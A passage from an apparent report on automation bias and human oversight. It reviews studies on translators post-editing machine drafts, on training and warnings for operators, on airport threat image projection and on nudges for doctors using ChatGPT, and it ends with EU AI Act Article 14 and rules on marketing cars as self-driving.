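A translator who post-edits only the sentences that score badly, as in the earlier example of the German manual, has a job like a reviewer's, because the software has already picked out the doubtful cases. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that translation firms widely use quality estimation to sort drafts this way. But translators also post-edit whole documents, which is closer to monitoring. Most of the draft may be fine, and the translator has to notice the parts that aren't.

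Some translation studies do compare assisted work with unaided work. In 2013, Green, Heer and Manning compared translators working from scratch with translators correcting a machine's draft, from English into Arabic, French and German. Correcting the draft, known as post-editing, was faster and, to the researchers' surprise, produced better translations. Sarti and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) showing that post-editing makes translators more productive without lowering quality in several subject areas.

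These results count against the critics' claim, at least for the overall quality of a translation. But the 2013 drafts were much clumsier than today's, so their mistakes were probably easier to notice. A good average can also hide a few dangerous errors. If the machine slightly improves 50 sentences in a 500-sentence manual but reverses the meaning of one safety warning, the average quality may rise while the manual becomes less safe.

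### Highlighting doubtful words

Sarti and colleagues tested whether highlighting doubtful words helps translators find errors. Their study involved 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the main post-editing task, working from English into Italian or Dutch. Each corrected 64 machine-translated medical abstracts and social media posts.

Six of the 24 translators saw no highlights. Another six saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which was meant to be the best help available. For the other 12, software chose which words to highlight, based either on the translation model's uncertainty or on training with examples of errors that people had marked.

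The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation. Other professionals later counted the remaining errors of all kinds in a sample of 148 passages.

| Draft | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 44% | 19 | 24 |
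| Highlights based on other translators' changes | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Highlights based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Highlights from trained software | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Even without highlights, post-editing removed many major errors. But these professionals missed more than half of the planted ones, though they knew they were correcting a machine's work. This suggests that the draft can introduce errors a translator working from scratch would be unlikely to make, and some of the planted errors were of this kind, such as replacing one number with another. It isn't a fair test of the draft, however, because the researchers chose the errors, and people translating from scratch also make mistakes. The study had no group translating from scratch, so it can't show whether post-editing left more serious errors overall.

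Only ten of the 24 translators corrected the missing negation, an error similar to the missing "not" in the valve instruction. Both kinds of software had highlighted the passage in both languages, but translators who saw the highlights did no better than those who saw none. This may be because highlights can only mark words that are there, so they don't make a missing word obvious.

Highlights helped more with other errors. The trained software marked six of the planted errors in both languages, and translators who saw its highlights corrected 78% of these, compared with 61% for translators without highlights. It failed to mark three errors in either language, and translators with highlights corrected 36% of those, compared with 39% for those without. So the highlights seem to have drawn attention to some errors without making people much more likely to miss the rest. Each figure comes from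 only six translators, though, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Detecting errors was clearly only part of the difficulty. Highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators who saw them left 40% of the errors uncorrected. They may have stopped taking the highlights seriously because many of the highlighted words were fine. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Others noticed that the software had missed errors, so they sensibly ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

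The overall error counts are harder to explain. In Italian, translators who saw highlights marking the model's uncertainty left more than twice as many major errors as those without highlights, while in Dutch they left fewer. With highlights, Italian translators also edited more, changing between 12% and 16% of the text instead of 5%, while Dutch translators edited less, changing between 9% and 11% instead of 14%.

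Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. Only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language, so some may also have been more careful or edited more heavily than others. The Dutch result is still worth following up because the translators edited less overall and concentrated on the highlighted words, as people would if they assumed that unmarked text was safe to leave alone.

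No kind of highlight consistently made people faster. About two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts, but about the same share were faster on social media posts. Translators may look up a highlighted medical term in a dictionary, whereas an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. Translators who worked faster didn't improve the drafts any less, so speed alone isn't a sign of carelessness.

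The study also reveals a problem with using software to judge post-editors' work. Professional raters found that post-editing had greatly improved the medical texts, but scores from a leading quality estimation model showed no improvement. A firm that relied on that model might conclude that it no longer needed people to check medical translations. It could also choose the wrong sentences for them to check.

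Researchers could adapt the three-group experiment proposed earlier to test whether expectations matter in translation. Two groups would correct identical drafts, one believing that a colleague wrote them and the other that a machine did. A third group would translate the same documents from scratch.

### Time, feedback, pay and responsibility

Moderators and translators both work under time pressure, but the figures available for the two jobs measure different things. Facebook typically takes 9.2 hours to act on a user's notice of illegal content. Much of that is presumably time in the queue, so it is a poor measure of how long a reviewer spends on a post. The fastest Dutch translators in the highlighting study processed more than 300 characters a minute. At that speed, a passage of average length takes roughly 25 seconds, which isn't long to read the original, compare it with the draft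 and make corrections.

Reviewers and translators may not learn about their mistakes. A platform can audit its reviewers and study successful appeals, but this improves a reviewer's judgement only if someone tells them the results. A freelance translator may hear nothing unless a client complains. People's own impressions are a poor substitute for this feedback. Translators who saw highlights corrected more of the planted errors than those who didn't, but most of them said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

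Low pay is a complaint in both jobs. APC, a group that campaigns on digital rights, argues in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that moderation has long depended on underpaid and outsourced workers. Harrison Dupré describes similar criticism of Sama, a company that supplied moderators to Meta in Kenya. One translator in the highlighting study said post-editing "makes you less in touch with the texts and often poorly paid". If firms pay less for post-editing because the machine has done most of the work, translators have a reason to spend less time looking for the errors that remain.

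Reviewers also have to look at disturbing material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, told Elton that it included child sexual exploitation, terrorism and self-harm. Automation could spare people much of this, but Meta says its software lets reviewers concentrate on more severe posts, so those who remain may see more distressing material in each hour of work. Distress could make them less accurate even if they judged the software's abilities correctly.

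The jobs also differ in who answers for mistakes. A moderator applies a platform's rules, and users appeal against the platform's decision. A freelance translator is usually responsible for the finished text and may have to answer for machine errors they missed. That gives translators a stronger reason to check the draft carefully, but also makes them easier to blame if a client has paid for only a quick check.

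## Tests of remedies

Researchers have tested several remedies for poor backup work, mostly in laboratories. One is holding people responsible for the result, which can make translators more careful. A remedy can work only if it deals with the cause. For example, a rest break won't help an alert driver who is waiting for the car to brake.

### Letting people see the machine fail

If people do badly because they expect the machine to cope, seeing it fail should help more than being told that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

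The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During an hour of training, half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it work perfectly. All the students then used the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Of the ten students who had only heard the warning, eight (80%) failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with two of the 11 (18%) who had seen misses in training. The groups were tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. By the thirteenth fault the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. One real failure had apparently taught the first group what the second group learned in training. Learning this in training is safer, because the first obstacle a car misses on the road could kill someone.

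Including failures in the training did not make it longer. Afterwards, students who had seen failures looked up about 19 readings a minute when nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 in the other group. The remedy takes extra time mainly because of this added checking.

The lesson was also narrow. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed its advice, and those who had seen it miss faults did no better. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't check more while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a machine to distrust, so trainers need to show them every important kind of failure. This may be why some drivers on the Swedish test track who had seen the car drift out of its lane were still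 unprepared when it failed to avoid a rubbish bag.

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, so making them check more would not have helped. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That fits these results if it means training can reduce the problem but not remove it.

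The students took the test straight after their training, so it is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found that in a similar task, failures affected people's behaviour more than good experiences did. But someone who supervises a reliable machine for years will have many good experiences between failures.

### Warnings and accountability

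Warning people takes less effort than staging a failure. In the follow-up experiment with 144 students described earlier, Skitka gave some the usual instruction that they could check the flight aid against their instruments. She told others that they must check it. A third group also heard about the two errors people tend to make with such aids, missing events the aid doesn't announce and following its wrong instructions.

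| Instructions before the flight | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a clear difference, and it didn't help students notice events the aid failed to announce. Showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect on either error. Adding a second crew member to help watch the instruments had no effect either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Uber's return to two people per test car may still have been sensible, since a colleague can object to the driver using a phone even if that colleague is no better at noticing hazards.

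*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), a study of hiring software, also found that the content of a warning matters. Its 93 participants, mostly students, each chose five of ten applicants for two jobs, using a dashboard that rated them. For each job, the researchers had made the software overrate two applicants and underrate one. Participants who read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information examined the applications more thoroughly than those who read only basic instructions.

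Another group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They felt more responsible than the others but didn't check the ratings more. Across the whole experiment, people who checked more tended to choose better applicants, though this may be because careful people do both.

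Accountability has worked better when people had to answer for the result. According to *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that holding people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in a flight simulator. This is consistent with people neglecting to check because the effort seems wasted or because they think the machine is in charge. The drawback is the time they then spend checking.

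The result may not carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation bias*, 1998) put experienced airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but the researchers hadn't created that feeling. Pilots know that a mistake can end a career or a life, so an experimenter can add little pressure. An employer's sterner warnings about blame might likewise establish who is responsible for a mistake without improving oversight.

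### Hiding known threats among the luggage

Airports have the most experience of a different remedy, inserting cases with known answers into ordinary work. The system, called *threat image projection*, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Regulators in many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

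A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The projections make threats less rare, so a careful look is more likely to find one. Screeners also learn from the feedback how well they are doing, which they can almost never learn from real bombs.

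*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a workplace. It covers about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners who caught more projections were more likely to catch these items.

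So the projections measure something real, but every screener saw them, so the study can't show whether they made anyone better at finding threats. To test that, an airport would have to compare screeners who see projections with screeners who don't, using the same smuggled items for both groups.

The projections take little of the screeners' time. About 2.9% of bags at this airport had one, so screeners had to look again at no more than about three bags in every 100. Buser and colleagues found that a reasonably reliable score for one screener takes about 100 projections, or about 3,400 bags at that rate. The images must also be hard enough, because if nearly everyone catches more than 90% of them, the scores hardly distinguish good screeners from poor ones.

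Fake threats may also teach people to recognize signs that a threat is fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on images from their own airport. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found those threats more easily. The overall effect was modest, with the researchers estimating that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the projections without the odd angles, instead of 11.7%.

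Other kinds of backup work could use the same method. A platform could add posts with known answers to a reviewer's queue. A software company could add a harmful command that can't run to the requests an AI agent's user has to approve. The method would suit approvals especially well, because most real requests are harmless and users get no feedback when they approve a bad one. But an organisation can plant only the kinds of failure it already knows about. It also can't safely make a car ignore a real lorry to test whether the driver is paying attention.

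### Handing back control, and watching the driver

Another remedy is to give the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people supervise a computer that monitored engine gauges in a flight simulator. Some of them took over this task for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and afterwards they caught more of the computer's failures than those who had not.

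This could help with fading attention and lost awareness, and over a longer period with lost skill, but people do without the machine's help for those ten minutes. The benefit also has limits. In the 1992 experiment described earlier, people switched between manual and automated work every ten minutes, yet noticed at most half of the computer's staged lapses during the automated periods. The Polish colonoscopy centres used AI for only some examinations, and their doctors' unaided results still fell. If AI caused that fall, occasional practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

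People can also take turns monitoring, as airport screeners do when they move to another position, usually after about 20 minutes at the X-ray machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar rotation for people who oversee software agents, along with practice to preserve their skills and deliberate pauses to make them think. These recommendations draw on older research about automation and still need testing with agents.

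Camera-based reminders to watch the road are worth having in cars. They take none of the driver's time and deal directly with one symptom of inattention, and a driver who is asleep can't respond to anything. But they can't correct a mistaken belief about what the car will do. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were already looking ahead, and had expected the car to act. A weak version can also fail easily on real roads, as the two fatal Ford crashes show.

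### Asking people to judge first

People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. One remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think*, using questions about the nutritional content of meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to reveal it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than they were when shown the AI's answer with an explanation from the start.

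Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least. Judging first takes more time than most remedies, because the person has to do the whole task on every case. If an organisation introduced the AI to save labour, it loses most of that saving.

The later heart-sound trial gives a strong reason not to rely on having people judge first, since those who did still abandoned right answers to match a failing AI. Forming an opinion first isn't enough if people trust the machine more than themselves. Judging first may still be useful because an organisation that records the first answers can see how accurate its staff are without the machine and whether that accuracy is changing.

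### A traffic light for doctors

Warnings are more useful if they appear on the cases that need attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

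Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

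That is a useful gain, though the interval includes very small gains. For comparison, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the similar trial in Pakistan. A light takes only a moment to read, and ideally the doctor spends extra time only on doubtful cases.

It is less clear why the doctors improved. The paper describes the measure as a nudge, but the light also gave doctors new information, three other models' assessments of the advice, which turned some of their monitoring into something closer to deferral. The general accuracy figure may have contributed little, and it could do harm if the AI later got worse, as in the heart-sound trial.

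The test may also overstate how well the lights work. Other models could fairly easily detect errors that researchers inserted on purpose, but they may be worse at detecting a language model's natural errors, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong diagnosis might then make a doctor even less likely to question it. A trial using ChatGPT's own mistakes would test this, and a third group working without AI would show whether the lights bring doctors back up to their unaided level.

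### Machines that stop by themselves

All these measures are intended to help people catch failures better. A designer can instead remove the duty to monitor by building a machine that reaches a safe state by itself when it has trouble. Level 4 cars are meant to work this way. Nobody has to stay alert, so it doesn't matter if people get bored or overconfident.

In the earlier driving example, a monitor had to catch 80 of the machine's 100 failures to match an unaided driver. Without a monitor, the machine must detect those 80 itself and stop safely. It can fail to do so, as in the Tempe crash, when Uber's software didn't detect an emergency until it was too late to stop.

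A needless stop by such a machine usually does less harm than a missed failure. With the same rate of false alarms as the monitor in that example, it would make 99 needless stops to prevent 80 errors. That may be acceptable for a taxi on a quiet street. On a motorway, a stationary car is itself a danger, as the two Ford crashes showed, so the vehicle has to leave the road before it stops.

A safe state is much easier to reach in some tasks than in others. A doubtful translation can stay unpublished until someone reads it, and a software agent can work on a copy of the files. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its pilots can't give up monitoring altogether. Waymo's cars do have a safe state, and they drive without anyone watching each one. By the company's own count, they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

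### Giving people a continuing share of the work

The other structural choice is to keep people doing part of the task, so that they stay in practice and know what is happening. The best example from real work is breast screening, where radiologists still read every scan. Their effort is seldom wasted, but the organisation saves less labour than it could have.

But the person's share has to include the part of the task where the machine may fail. In the flight simulators, people steered throughout and still neglected the gauges that the computer monitored. Steering competed for their attention and gave them no information about the gauges. Similarly, holding the steering wheel didn't help the drivers on the Swedish test track, perhaps because the car was doing the steering.

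A better design would have the person work with the same information that reveals the machine's failures. In a car, the driver could steer while the software brakes only when needed, as in automatic emergency braking. A data analyst could choose a method before the agent recommends one, though the heart-sound trial suggests that some analysts would then switch to the agent's choice.

### What European law requires

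Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies mainly on the people who oversee AI systems. Companies must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that overseers can notice problems, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, according to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026).

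Some experiments come close to testing these duties. Explaining automation bias to students reduced only one of their two kinds of error, and telling people about a legal duty to verify didn't make them check more. A company could therefore brief its staff accurately on Article 14 and still leave much of the problem unsolved.

Sterz and colleagues assess the article against a more demanding standard. They argue that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce the risk. A working stop button provides only the first of these. The other three depend on training, workload and shift length, which the designer of an AI system may not control.

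In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make the broader criticism that lawmakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, assuming that the strengths of the two will simply combine. But a person and a machine working together can fail in ways that neither would alone, and the law seldom gives the person what they need to prevent this.

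The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, so their criticism doesn't depend on preferring people or machines. They want lawmakers to decide what role the person should serve. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and skill, while someone who is there to treat an applicant with dignity may need none of the machine's data. Adding a person to take the blame will not make the system safer. They also recommend regulating the whole system, including its design and staffing, and point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models.

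Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act answers part of their criticism by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority. But as McClune complains, it is still unclear how companies should meet this requirement. One useful test would be to plant known errors in the work, as airports do with security screeners, and measure how many the overseers catch.

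### Rules on calling a car "self-driving"

Some laws restrict marketing that could lead drivers to expect autonomy. Since January 2023, California has banned manufacturers and dealers from naming or advertising partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, and lets ministers reserve particular terms for vehicles authorised as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

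These rules take none of drivers' time and address a real source of confusion, though the Maryland naming experiment left unclear how much a name affects safety. A law can change how a system is advertised, but drivers will also form expectations from every trip on which nothing goes wrong.
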